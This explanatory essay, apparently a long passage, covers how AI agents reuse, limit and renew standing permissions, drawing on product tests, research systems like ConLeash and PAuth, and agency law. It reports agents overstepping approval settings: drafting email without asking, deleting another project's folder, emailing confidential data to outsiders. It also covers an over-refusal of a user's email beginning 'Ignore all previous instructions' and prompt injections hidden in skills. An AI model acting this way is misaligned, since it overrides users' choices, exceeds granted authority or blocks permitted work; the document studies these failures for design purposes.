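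The products mostly either asked for permission very often or left decisions to a model that the user could barely control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that involved a permission, and users could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode had no permission settings for the browser and opened Gmail without asking, although chat mode needed approval to use the same mailbox.

The Claude chatbot lets users set each tool to "Needs approval". Even with this setting on for email drafts, Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the request as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. Because a draft is easy to delete, creating one without asking may have been less trouble for the user than asking, but the user had chosen to require approval, and nothing in the product indicated that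 a model could override that choice.

The table combines these tests with the companies' documentation. The rows for Claude's chatbot, Cowork and the two ChatGPT modes describe what Michael and Roesner observed, and these products may have changed since. The table shows Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's tool for operating a browser, under the rules of Claude Code's auto mode.

| Agent and setting | Proceeds without asking | Asks the user | Blocks |
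|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual mode | File reads in the project, read-only commands | Most edits, commands and network use | Whatever a deny rule covers |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Reads, project edits, actions the classifier allows | Actions under an "ask" rule, deletion of vital folders, actions after repeated blocks | By default, force pushes, live deployments and mass deletion of cloud storage, unless suitably authorized |
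| Codex, on-request | Edits and commands within the sandbox | Edits elsewhere, network use, destructive calls to other apps | Anything outside the sandbox that the user declines |
| Codex, Auto-review | The same, plus requests the reviewer approves | Rarely, when Codex stops after a denial | Critical-risk actions, and high-risk ones without enough authorization |
| Codex, never ask, sandbox on | Whatever the sandbox permits | Nothing | Everything else |
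| Claude chatbot | Tools set to "Always allow", and some email drafts | Other uses of tools set to "Needs approval" | Tools set to "Blocked" |
| Claude Cowork | File actions the user has already permitted in that session | New kinds of file access | Access the user declines |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Nothing that involves a permission | Every action that involves one | Requests that fail OpenAI's safety checks |
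| ChatGPT, agent mode | Browser actions, including opening Gmail | No permission requests | Nothing the user can set |
| Claude in Chrome | Visits to addresses the user named and to trusted internal sites | Actions after repeated blocks | Actions that could send page content or passwords to another site |

A block can also result from a false alarm. ChatGPT's chat mode refused to send an email that began "Ignore all previous instructions", although Michael and Roesner had written the email and asked ChatGPT to send it. The words resembled a prompt injection, but they came from the user, who had the authority to send them.

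The programming agents have the most detailed rules, many of which depend on facts a program can check, such as whether a file is inside the project. A browser agent has fewer such facts. Clicking a button may open a page, send a message or start a subscription, and the program around the model often can't determine which from the click alone.

A shopping agent can sort purchases more easily if it buys through a structured checkout, where the seller, the amount and the terms are separate fields, as they are in the payment protocol AP2. A program could then stop the June subscription payment because the charge recurs, without a model having to judge what the user meant in January. This works only if the user's original permission specified whether recurring charges were acceptable.

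## What a standing permission records and leaves out

A standing permission often begins when a program asks a user about one action, involving a particular file or recipient, and the user chooses "always allow". The program turns that choice into a rule for later actions that the user hasn't seen. The rule records only some features of the approved action, and the features it leaves out no longer limit the agent.

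### From a click to a stored rule

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to answer a customer's question about a product. To find the price, the agent asks to search a sales folder with a tool called fs.search. The user is tired of permission prompts and chooses "Always Allow".

The user approved a search for prices in one folder, but the program saves only the name of the search tool. Any later call to that tool matches the saved name, so the program runs it without asking, whatever the folder. In the example, the agent then searches the user's home directory and emails sensitive files from it to an outsider. The program permits both actions because the user has already allowed the search and email tools.

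The agent reaches these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. MCP requires the program that runs the agent to get the user's consent before using a tool, but leaves the details to that program. According to Li and colleagues, the standard provides no way to limit consent to particular arguments, such as one folder, or to withdraw it. The program therefore also determines how long the rule lasts. The rule may expire when the conversation ends, or remain until the user finds and deletes it in the settings.

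Some programs save more than the tool's name, though the extra information can be misleading. Claude Code can restrict a rule to one project, but for an MCP tool this only determines where the rule is active. While the agent works in the sales project, it can use fs.search without asking, and the search can still cover the whole home directory.

The patterns that programming agents save for typed commands, such as any command that begins with "pdflatex", can be both too narrow and too broad. The agent has to ask again about a different command that is just as harmless, while every command that fits the pattern runs without a check.

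Users also need a way to take a permission back. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents let users change their permissions later, but that most of the 21 research proposals they reviewed overlook this. Deleting a permission may not be enough to revoke access. The permission system AC4A, by Sharma and Grossman (2026), arranges resources in a hierarchy, so a user can give an agent access to July without opening the entire calendar. If the user has allowed both and deletes only the permission for July, the agent can still access July through the permission for the entire calendar.

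### One approval, three possible rules

The user in the sales example might have approved one action, reading the file prices.csv. The program could record that approval as permission for the tool, the folder or the exact file, and each choice would allow different later actions.

| Later action | Rule saves the tool | Rule saves the folder | Rule saves the exact file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read prices.csv again | Proceeds | Proceeds | Proceeds |
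| Read discounts.csv in the sales folder | Proceeds | Proceeds | Asks |
| Read salaries.csv in the payroll folder | Proceeds | Asks | Asks |

The folder rule uses a folder as a proxy for a kind of resource, so its accuracy depends on how well the user files things. If someone has put a list of customers' debts in the sales folder, the rule covers that list too.

None of the three rules limits what the agent does with a file. If the same tool can also delete files, a rule that records only the tool and the exact file would let the agent delete prices.csv without asking, even though the user only agreed to let the agent read it. The rule has to record the effect of the action as well as its target.

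### What an exact match leaves out

Even a rule that permits only reading prices.csv can let through something the user would reject. The user approved the rule so that the agent could answer a customer. A month later, a competitor writes, posing as a customer, and the agent reads the same file to draft a reply. The tool, file and effect are the same ones the user approved, but the purpose is different. If the agent also has a standing permission to answer emails, it sends the competitor the prices without asking the user.

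The file may also have changed. If a colleague has added a column with the company's profit margins, the old permission now covers information that wasn't in the file when the user agreed.

*Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, says that an approval covers one exact effect in one exact state, never a goal, and that the program should check the preconditions again just before it acts. A program can follow this advice for a file's contents by saving a digital fingerprint of them and asking for permission again if the fingerprint changes.

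Purpose is much harder to check because a tool call normally has no field for it. The agent could state its purpose, but the check would rely on the agent's account. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. In the sales example, that would mean checking both whether the agent may read the file and whether the current request calls for it.

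### How ConLeash limits a permission

ConLeash, the system that Li and colleagues propose, runs between the agent and its tools. It describes each call by four features:

- the source of the information (*l*<sub>i</sub>), such as a single file, its folder or the whole local disk
- its destination (*l*<sub>o</sub>), such as the agent's working memory, an internal network or the public internet
- its sensitivity (τ)
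- the effects of the call (*E*), such as reading, writing, deleting or running a program

A new call falls within an earlier permission, whose features carry a prime mark, only if it is no broader in any of the four:

*l*<sub>i</sub> ⊑ *l*<sub>i</sub>′, *l*<sub>o</sub> ⊑ *l*<sub>o</sub>′, τ ⊆ τ′ and *E* ⊆ *E*′.

Here ⊑ means "is the same as or lies within". Permission to read ordinary files in the sales folder therefore doesn't cover deleting one of them, reading a password file there, or sending a price list to an outside address. Because two folders can have the same four labels, ConLeash can also save a path, such as /project/sales/.

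When a call exceeds the limits, ConLeash asks the user and offers a choice of narrower or broader permissions. For a file in a program's library folder, it might offer permission for that file, the whole folder, or all the source code. The user's choice becomes a new rule. ConLeash also asks when the most specific rules that cover a call conflict.

Users can add prohibitions in ordinary language, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients", and later approvals can't override them. In the sales example, ConLeash would ask the user before letting the agent search the home directory. Even if the user agreed, ConLeash would block the email, because it tracks sensitive data when the agent copies or compresses that data.

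A language model assigns the four labels, and a logic program then uses them to make the decision. The same labels always lead to the same decision, but the model can assign the wrong labels. ConLeash also cannot express some limits, including time limits such as "allow for today".

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 constructed sequences of tool calls. It decided 98.2% of 3,538 calls correctly and flagged all 1,440 that went beyond an earlier permission. It caught 341 of 356 violations of users' prohibitions, a slightly lower rate. The researchers derived the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own procedure, so the results show that the system applies its definitions consistently but don't show whether those definitions match what users want.

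The same reservation applies to a test on 50 recorded work sessions from six developers. By ConLeash's definition, 291 of the 1,435 calls crossed a boundary. ConLeash detected 278 of them, and Claude Code's auto mode stopped six. With a lasting permission for each tool, none would have been detected. In one session, auto mode let an agent working on one project delete a folder in another. Li and colleagues point out that auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves and doesn't track what the user's earlier consent covered.

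Detecting 278 crossings would mean asking five or six questions per session, and the labels don't show how many of those calls the developers would have objected to. If they would have objected to one in 100, and a question costs €0.50 and stops six in ten unwanted actions, asking would be worthwhile only if an unwanted action cost more than about €83. Deleting another project's folder could easily cost that much, but reading a file in it probably wouldn't.

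### How 16 people used it

Li and colleagues also compared ConLeash with the usual "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" options in a study with 16 people. Each participant did three tasks with each system, answering permission requests while recorded tool calls played back. In four of the six tasks, the agent went beyond the user's request. In one of those four, it sent a project update to the right people and then emailed confidential revenue data to two outsiders.

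With ConLeash, 41.9% of tool calls ran without a question because they fell within a permission the participant had already given. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with the usual buttons, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. Participants seem to have been more willing to give a lasting permission when they could limit it.

Before the tasks, 13 of the 16 participants said that they use "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said that they read prompts carefully. If this is typical, many stored rules record a wish to get on with the work rather than a decision about future requests. In the study, however, participants rarely chose "Always Allow" with the usual buttons. A researcher moderated every session over a video call, which may have made them more careful than they are when alone, and 40 minutes of tasks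 may have been too short to tire them.

Sixteen people are too few to reliably estimate the share among users in general. In a random sample of that size, 13 out of 16 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 54% to 96%. This sample was not random, since the participants came from university mailing lists and LinkedIn. Nine of them used agents at least daily.

The 41.9% is just as hard to apply elsewhere, because it depends on the tasks. The researchers designed most of them to cross a boundary, which forces a question, and a permission has little time to be useful in a short task. The share could be much higher in a month of repetitive work on one project. A larger number of limited permissions also doesn't show that people chose the right limits, because someone who clicks to make a prompt disappear may pick the broadest option.

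### Permissions for a session or a task

Other systems limit the reuse of an approval in different ways. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) controls "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that users install to extend an agent. Each skill comes with a list of the permissions it needs and the limits on each. When an action requires confirmation, the user can allow it once, allow it for the session, or deny it.

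A session permission copies its limits from the original list, so it can't allow more than the list does, but it can allow more than the action the user saw. If the list permits writing anywhere in the project folder, a user who approves one write for the session also approves every other write in that folder. Whoever wrote the list therefore determines how broad the permission is. SkillGuard's records have fields for where a permission came from, when the user granted it and when it expires, which would help a user who later wonders why the agent didn't ask.

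In tests with malicious instructions hidden in skills, SkillGuard lowered the success rate of well-disguised attacks from 35.3% to 20.7% and of obvious ones from 36.7% to 18.0%. The tests automatically approved every request a skill had declared, so they don't show how people would use session permissions.

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for comparing ways to involve users in permission decisions. One of its assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule. Yan notes that, in tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case did not always fit a later one.

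Brigham and colleagues describe a situation in which someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, and the user may be the only one who knows whether the sender is a relative. Suppose the user says yes to a cousin and the assistant saves the rule "share reunion details with relatives". When the next email arrives, the assistant has to judge whether the sender is a relative, which is what it needed the user to tell it the first time. A rule for only the cousin's address would avoid this, but the assistant would have to ask again for every aunt and uncle. None of the six assistants performed best across all three scenarios and all three kinds of simulated user.

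An agent can also predict the user's answer instead of saving a rule. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues found that people's decisions vary with the context but are fairly consistent within the same context. They predicted these decisions with 85.1% accuracy. At that rate, about 15 in 100 predictions are wrong, and users can't inspect a prediction in advance as they can a written rule.

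*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth, which gives the agent no lasting permission. It is designed to replace OAuth, the standard websites usually use to give other programs access to an account. To let an agent send $100 to Bob through OAuth, the user has to permit transfers in general, and the bank never learns the intended amount or recipient. A spending limit doesn't solve this, because under a $500 limit the agent could still send $499 when the user asked for $100.

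With PAuth, the user signs the task, and each service works out which call to expect from the task's text. For example, a user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account. If Citi reports a balance of $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $101, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it before it reaches Chase. The permission ends when the task is finished.

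Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks and 634 calls they had altered, for instance by changing an amount. PAuth let every legitimate task run without asking the user and referred every altered call to the user. Approving each call separately would have interrupted the user far more often, because 44 of the tasks needed at least three tool calls.

These results depend on the user stating the task unambiguously and reviewing it carefully before signing. The January instruction to reorder ink would be too vague. The services also have to read the task, which reveals more to them than OAuth does. If a detail comes from a document, such as an email address in a contacts file, the service can't work it out from the task and has to ask.

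### Fewer questions or wider authority

A broader permission means fewer questions but more unwanted actions. The cut-offs for single actions can help decide how broad to make it. Suppose an agent reads 100 files in the sales folder and 10 elsewhere on the disk in a month. In the sales folder, the user would object to one read in 1,000, and each unwanted read would cost €20. Elsewhere, the user would object to one in 100, and each would cost €500, because some of those files are confidential. A question costs €0.50, and when asked, the user still approves four in ten unwanted reads. The table compares three policies, counting only the losses that questions would have prevented.

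| Policy | Questions | Cost of questions | Losses that questions would have prevented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 110 | €55 | €0 | €55.00 |
| Allow the sales folder | 10 | €5 | €1.20 | €6.20 |
| Allow the whole disk | 0 | €0 | €31.20 | €31.20 |

A user who can only choose between allowing the whole disk and being asked every time would be right to allow the whole disk. But that is five times as bad as allowing only the sales folder, which avoids the hundred questions that aren't worth asking and keeps the ten that are. A permission should therefore cover an additional kind of action only if the agent would be right to take it without asking, not because the permission as a whole is better than constant questions.

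A standing permission also lets one mistaken answer do more damage. Suppose an agent proposes the same kind of unwanted action ten times. If it asks each time and the user has an independent 40% chance of approving each action, an average of four go through, and the chance that all ten do is about one in 10,000. If it asks once for a standing permission and the user has the same 40% chance of saying yes, the average is still four, but there is a 40% chance that all ten go through. A user who fears one large loss more than several small ones should give narrower permissions than the average alone would justify.

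Permissions that are reasonable individually can also allow harm in combination. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that accumulated approvals can let an agent take harmful actions later without asking again.

A narrow permission is useful only if it records the feature that matters. If the ink buyer's permission had covered purchases from the usual seller's site, a system like ConLeash would have asked in June because the seller was new. But it might not have asked if the usual seller had started offering subscriptions.

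## When a standing permission should be renewed

A stored permission stays the same while the circumstances in which the user gave it change. Between January and June, the ink's seller, price and terms of sale can all change, and a software update can replace the model that runs the agent. The agent then has to decide whether to seek re-confirmation, which means asking again even though an earlier permission might already cover the action. It should ask only about changes that make the user noticeably more likely to object, or that mean going ahead against the user's wishes would do noticeably more harm.

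### When a human agent loses authority

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains an influential summary of the US rules for agents, people who act on behalf of someone else (the "principal"). Under section 3.09(2), an agent's authority ends when circumstances arise from which the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent", even if the principal hasn't withdrawn the instruction. For example, if someone asks an agent to buy silver and the price doubles overnight, the agent may have to conclude that the order no longer stands.

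Under section 2.01, an agent has authority only if the agent reasonably believes, when acting, that the principal wants the action. The January instruction is therefore evidence of what the ink user wants in June, but later events can outweigh it. An agent who overlooks an obvious change also loses authority, because the test in section 3.09 is what the agent should conclude.

The Restatement defines an agent as a person, so its rule applies to software only by analogy. It gives no probability for "no longer would assent", but the phrase seems to describe a principal who would more likely refuse than agree. Asking becomes worthwhile at a much lower probability of refusal. For the ink subscription, where the user approves four in ten unwanted actions, the agent should ask once the chance of an objection passes 0.42%. An employee who buys ink for an office would also phone before committing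 the employer to a subscription, even without believing the employer would refuse.

A principal can still be bound by a purchase made after the agent's authority has ended. Under section 3.11, the agent's apparent authority lasts as long as the seller can reasonably believe that the agent still has permission. In *Anumati*, a proposal for recording what agents agree to, Kadaboina (2026) adds that the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act binds people to contracts formed by their electronic agents, even if they are unaware of those contracts. A shopping agent therefore protects its user better by checking before it buys than by relying on a right to cancel.

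### What each change does to *p* and *L*

The agent has a reason to ask again if a change raises *p*, the probability that the user would object, or *L*, the loss from an unwanted action.

| What has changed | Chance of an objection (*p*) | Loss (*L*) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Rises | Usually unchanged | The user now prints at work |
| Amount | Rises | Rises | A cartridge costs €60 instead of €38 |
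| Recipient | Rises | Rises if refunds are harder to get | An unknown seller offers the ink |
| Wording of the terms | Rises | Often rises sharply | The purchase becomes a subscription |
| Agent or model | Estimates become less reliable | Rises if the agent gains new powers | An update lets the agent pay by bank transfer |
| Elapsed time | Rises slowly | Usually unchanged | The user last confirmed two years ago |
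| Cumulative use | May rise | Adds up | The agent orders every month instead of every second month |

Two changes together can justify asking again when neither would alone. Suppose an order has a 1% chance of an objection and a possible loss of €8. If only the chance rises, to 4%, or only the loss, to €32, the expected loss is 32 cents. A question that stops six in ten unwanted orders then saves 19 cents, less than the 50 cents it costs to ask. If both rise, the expected loss is €1.28 and the question saves 77 cents, so asking is worthwhile, but an agent that checks each change separately would not ask.

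The agent should compare the new order with the last one the user knowingly approved. It doesn't need to ask about a change that lowers both *p* and *L*, such as the usual seller cutting the price by €2.

### Renewal in payments and logins

European payment rules require banks to authenticate customers again when they change the terms of a standing permission. For a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, the bank must authenticate the customer when they set up or amend the series, but can skip authentication for later payments. The bank must also authenticate a customer who creates or changes a list of trusted payees, but can then skip authentication for payments to anyone on the list. The list is a broader permission than a fixed series because the amounts can vary.

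In India, a customer who lets a merchant charge a card regularly has to pass an extra check at the start, and another for any charge above a set amount, which the Reserve Bank of India raised from ₹5,000 to ₹15,000 in 2022. The customer's bank must also send a notice before each charge, which gives the customer a chance to stop it.

RFC 9470, an extension to OAuth, lets a service reject a request if the user logged in too long ago or by too weak a method, even when the program's access is still valid. The program then sends the user to log in again. A shop could accept last month's login for viewing old orders but require a new one before accepting a new delivery address. Like a bank's challenge, the new login confirms the user's identity but doesn't confirm what they want.

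Since version 11, Android has reset an app's permissions, such as camera and location access, after a few months without use, and the app has to ask again when the user returns. An app in daily use keeps its permissions however old they are. A shopping agent with standing permission to buy printer ink could similarly ask again before its first order in a year, since the user may have replaced the printer.

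In the payment protocol AP2, the user's permission, called an Intent Mandate, can set the conditions for its own renewal. If the mandate names one merchant and the agent finds ink only at another, or only after the expiry date, the agent needs a new mandate. The user signs each mandate, so others can check what the user accepted. But a mandate as open as AP2's sample would allow the agent to buy from the unknown ink seller without a new one.

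### When the agent itself has changed

A user gives permission to an agent with a particular model, memory and set of tools, any of which can change while the permission is in force. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a programming agent with permission to find out why a test fails. The agent might later save untrusted text as a rule for itself, replace a local test with one that uses the network, or hand part of the job to another agent. The changed agent keeps the access the user granted to the earlier version.

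Zhang and Zhang propose two limits, both fixed when the user gives permission. A "transition envelope" lists the kinds of change that the permission survives, and any other change suspends it. An "effect ceiling", *B*, limits what the agent can ever do under the permission. (This *B* is a set of actions, not the benefit in the cost formulas.) The agent's active authority can shrink at any time but can grow only on specified evidence. If the system proposes the authority *P*<sub>prop</sub>, the agent receives

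*P* = *P*<sub>prop</sub> ∩ *B*,

which is the part of the proposal that lies within the ceiling.

For the ink, the ceiling could be single cartridges for up to €50 from three named shops, with only the usual shop active at first. If that shop runs out, the system could activate a second one without asking the user, if there is good evidence that the agent orders reliably. The system could not add a subscription, however many orders succeed, because only the user can replace the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang justify this strictness on the grounds that evidence of good performance often comes from the same session that would gain more authority from it, so the agent could help make the case for expanding its own authority.

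The two limits can give different results. A switch to a model from another company might suspend the permission even though the next order is the usual €38 cartridge, while an update that the envelope allows would not suspend it. A permission can also become outdated when the agent hasn't changed, for example when a programming task moves from testing code to publishing it. Zhang and Zhang prove that the ceiling holds if the monitoring program detects every relevant action and the agent can't alter that program. They don't test which changes users would want the envelope to allow.

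A new model changes which orders the agent proposes and how reliably it notices a recurring charge, but it doesn't change whether the user wants a particular cartridge. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* distinguishes between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies. A test of version 17 of an agent's software remains valid after the update to version 18, but it may no longer apply to the agent in use. Any authority based on the test then needs new evidence, unless the test's stated scope covers the update. A developer can often provide this evidence by testing the new version once, which takes much less effort than asking every user to renew every permission.

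Kadaboina's proposal applies renewal to the terms that an agent accepts from other services. It has three triggers:

- The service publishes a new policy. The agent fetches it, compares it with the old one and decides again.
- The agent's capabilities change. A digital fingerprint covers its model, tools and settings, and if the fingerprint changes, the agent has to reassess every clause it previously accepted.
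- The person for whom the agent acts changes. The agent then needs a completely new consent record in the new person's name.

The consent record can specify whether it lapses after a new policy, a change in the agent, or either. Kadaboina suggests that a financial service might choose the strictest setting and require renewal after either change, while a low-stakes service might require it only after a new policy. Strict triggers add little work for users because the agent does the rereading. Each clause also has a permanent identifier, which the service must replace if the clause's meaning changes, so the agent can find the altered clauses without rereading the whole policy. If the ink seller added a clause about automatic renewal, the agent could show the user only that clause.

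One weakness of the scheme is that the agent reports its own fingerprint and the service can't verify it. Kadaboina's working demonstration with two agents doesn't show whether three triggers are enough or whether they fire too often.

### Permissions that end with their purpose

Some permissions serve a single step of a task and should end with it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a programming agent that changes one file and then briefly needs a second. The paper's system, PORTICO, grants access to the second file if the written contract for the task allows it, and withdraws access once the tests pass. To get access again, the agent needs a new event from a trusted source, such as the start of another phase or a person's approval, and its own claim that it needs the file isn't enough.

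Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reread the file, PORTICO refused every time and the other system allowed it every time. In six other cases, the agent tried to use an expired permission to write to a file. PORTICO allowed none of these attempts, and the other system allowed all six. These results confirm that the mechanism works, but a system that never withdraws permissions was bound to fail these tests. The tests didn't measure how often agents misuse old permissions in ordinary work.

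PORTICO also prevented some legitimate work. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, the agent completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of permitted tools and files. Some of PORTICO's grants were too narrow, and sometimes the agent had no way to request what it needed. With a version of PORTICO that allowed no temporary permissions, the agent completed only 21%, so temporary access recovered most of the work that a strict initial limit would have blocked.

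This method requires a clear sign that the purpose has ended. An agent can see when tests pass, but the ink permission lasts until the user no longer needs the printer, and the agent may never find that out. Agency law has the same gap. Under section 3.07, a principal's death ends an agent's authority only once the agent has notice of it. A shopping agent without notice of the user's death could keep ordering cartridges for months.

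A time limit is useful in such cases. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes a protocol for agents that delegate work to other agents. If the delegating agent stops running, the authority it passed on expires within a set period. The ink permission could similarly expire if the user hadn't used the shop account or spoken to the agent for several months.

### Asking once about many ink orders

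Suppose an unwanted cartridge costs the user €8 in postage and effort to return, and a question costs €0.50. The user approves four in ten unwanted orders even when asked, so asking prevents only six in ten. Asking about a single order is therefore worthwhile only when the chance that it is unwanted exceeds 0.50/(0.6 × 8), or 10.4%. If the chance is 1%, the question saves less than five cents on average, so the agent should order without asking.

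One answer can also settle many orders. If the user has stopped wanting the ink and nobody notices, the same objection applies to every later order. For a question that covers *N* orders, the cut-off becomes

*p* > *k* / ((1 − *m*)*NL*),

where *k* is the cost of asking and *m* the probability that the user approves something unwanted. With 12 orders, the possible loss is €96 and the cut-off falls to 0.87%. At 1%, a single review costs 50 cents and saves about 58. Asking before each of the 12 orders would cost about €6 and save less than €1. An occasional review is therefore worthwhile even though asking every time is not.

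The calculation assumes that the user wouldn't notice the unwanted cartridges, but they probably would once they had three unopened boxes. If they then stopped the orders, the possible loss would be €24 and the cut-off 3.5%, so a review at 1% would not be worth its cost. Reviews are more useful for actions that leave no physical sign, such as renewing a software licence or reading a folder of private files.

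How often to review depends on how quickly users change their minds. Let *h* be the chance that the user stops wanting the ink between one order and the next. On average, the unwanted orders continue for about half an interval before the next review. The 40% chance of a mistaken approval adds another two thirds of an interval. With *N* orders between reviews, the average cost per order is therefore roughly *k*/*N* + (7/6)*hLN*, which is lowest when

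*N* = √(6*k* / (7*hL*)).

If *h* is one in 2,000, the agent should review the permission about every ten orders. If users change their minds four times as often, it should review it about every five orders. A developer therefore needs only a rough estimate of *h*, because a fourfold error changes the best interval only twofold.

An agent could send a notice before each order, like those that Indian banks send, which would take less of the user's attention than a question. Suppose that reading the notice takes attention worth 5 cents and leads the user to stop three in ten unwanted orders. The notice would then be worthwhile if the chance that the user would object to the order were above 2.1%, compared with 10.4% for a question.

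### The subscription is a new decision

The January permission and the orders since then were for single cartridges, so the agent has to judge the June subscription separately. The earlier cut-offs of 0.42% and 10.6% still apply. The agent should proceed only if fewer than one user in 240 would object to a recurring charge from an unknown seller, which is hard to believe.

If the chance is 5%, the average cost is €10 for proceeding, €9.50 for refusing and €4.50 for asking, so the agent should ask. If the chance is 20%, asking costs €16.50 on average and refusing costs €8, so the agent should leave the subscription alone and tell the user that the usual ink is unavailable.

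If the user agrees, the new permission covers this seller's ink at €20 a month and removes most of the reason for the January permission. An agent that kept both might buy an extra cartridge whenever a delivery was late, so it should suspend the January permission while the subscription runs. In Zhang and Zhang's model, the agent can do this without asking, because authority can be reduced freely. If the user declines, the January permission still covers single cartridges.

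### A price that creeps up

Suppose the usual cartridge costs €38 and its price rises by 3% with every order. An agent that compares each price with the previous one never finds a large change, but after 12 increases the user is paying €54. The agent should therefore compare each price with the last one the user approved. If it asks once the total increase exceeds 10%, it will ask at the fourth increase, when the cartridge costs about €43. If the user agrees, the agent then compares later prices with €43.

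An extra €5 on that order would rarely justify a question by itself, but the answer also covers later orders, so the reasoning for reviews applies. Users who dislike such questions can set a maximum price at the start. A seller who knew the 10% margin could stay just below it, much as fraudsters cluster just below Amazon's threshold for investigating orders. Combining the margin with a limit on total annual spending may be safer.

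### Permission from a spouse

Suppose the card's owner gave the January instruction, and in June the owner's spouse tells the agent to take out the subscription. A change of person requires new consent under Kadaboina's third trigger. The spouse's wish is still good evidence of what the household wants. It might lower the chance that the owner objects from 5% to 1%, but that is still above the lower cut-off of 0.42%, so the agent should ask the owner.

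A couple can settle this in advance. Under section 3.16 of the Restatement, two people can appoint an agent together as "coprincipals". They might tell a shopping agent that either can approve household purchases up to €50 but subscriptions need the card owner's approval. Jenkins and colleagues argue that agents acting for several people need ways for the group to consent and negotiate.

An instruction to stop is easier to handle. If either spouse says that the household needs no more ink, the agent can pause the orders before asking the other spouse. The worst likely result is an empty printer, which costs €10 in the earlier example.

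### An emergency

Suppose the user has to print documents for a court hearing the next morning, and only the subscription's first delivery would arrive in time. Missing that delivery might cost the user €150 instead of €10. This raises the upper cut-off from 10.6% to 65% but leaves the lower one at 0.42%. The agent should therefore ask in many cases where it would otherwise refuse. The emergency doesn't justify skipping the question if the user can answer.

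If the user can't be reached, the agent can only proceed or refuse. The cut-off between the two rises from 4.8% to 43%, so the agent could reasonably subscribe in many more cases, unless the user or a fixed limit has ruled it out. It should tell the user immediately, while cancelling is still easy. Evidence of urgency should come from the user's own messages or calendar, because a seller's claim that only two subscriptions are left is not evidence about the hearing.

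Permission given in an emergency should also end when the emergency does. If the user says, "Buy it from anyone, I need it tonight," the agent should stop buying from unknown sellers once the ink arrives. Otherwise, the permission becomes the kind of lingering authority that Santos-Grueiro describes.

### A user who said "never ask me again"

This request may mean that the user finds questions very annoying. If a question costs €5 instead of €0.50, asking about a single usual order is never worthwhile, and a review of 12 orders is worthwhile only when the chance of an objection is above 8.7%. The agent can therefore follow the request almost literally for the usual cartridges.

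For the subscription, the agent should now ask only when the chance that the user would object is between 4.2% and 5.6%. Below that range, it should subscribe without asking in many cases where it would previously have asked. Above it, the agent should refuse, so the user's dislike of questions doesn't justify approving everything. When the agent can't estimate the chance of an objection well enough to choose, leaving the printer empty is the smaller risk.

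A standing permission may also cover less than its wording suggests. Under section 8.06 of the Restatement, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach an agent's duties, such as acting with a conflict of interest, and can choose not to hear the details. But the consent must concern a specific act, or a specified type of act that the principal could reasonably expect in the ordinary course. By analogy, a user who said "never ask me again" about €38 cartridges agreed to more cartridges, but not to a subscription from an unfamiliar seller.

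The agent can avoid most of this uncertainty by asking one question when the user makes the request: "If the price or terms change, should I buy anyway or skip the order?" The user can still change the answer later. Section 3.10 similarly lets a principal withdraw an agent's authority regardless of what the two had agreed.

### Renewal and approval fatigue

One objection to renewal is that it adds questions to a system that already asks too many. Kadaboina built a service that made users accept each new version of a company's terms before they could continue. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. The records proved which version each person had accepted, but not that anyone had understood it.

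Even a small loss of attention can make routine renewals harmful. Suppose a user has 30 standing permissions and renews each one every three months, or 120 questions a year. If every renewal has the same costs and benefits as the ink review, they save about €9 a year in total. But if the questions make the user careless enough to approve 50% of unwanted actions instead of 40%, each renewal loses 2 cents on average. The user also gives worse answers to more important questions. With ten questions a year about actions that have a 5% chance of an objection and a possible loss of €200, the additional mistakes cost an average of €10 a year.

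Triggers can avoid most of these questions. If only three of the 30 permissions change in a way that matters, the user makes three decisions instead of 120. Jenkins and colleagues mention a similar approach, in which the agent learns what the user wants and asks only when it departs from the expected path. Li and colleagues' ConLeash already asks again when a tool call crosses the boundary of an earlier permission.

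But users can change their minds without doing anything that would set off a trigger. An agent may still need to ask them to review its permissions occasionally, perhaps with a yearly list of active permissions that starts with the most expensive and those it hasn't used for months. Users might skim this list too, so it should leave out permissions whose misuse would do too little harm to justify the time spent reading about them.

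No published study seems to have tested such thresholds in deployed agents. Santos-Grueiro's experiments used written contracts instead of real users' wishes, and the proposals by Zhang and Zhang and Kadaboina have not been tested with users. Jenkins and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of 30 experts in March 2026, say that when an agent should ask is an open question. In a useful trial, researchers would randomly assign users to fixed renewal dates, triggers or no renewal for several months, and then ask them which of the agent's actions they had not wanted.
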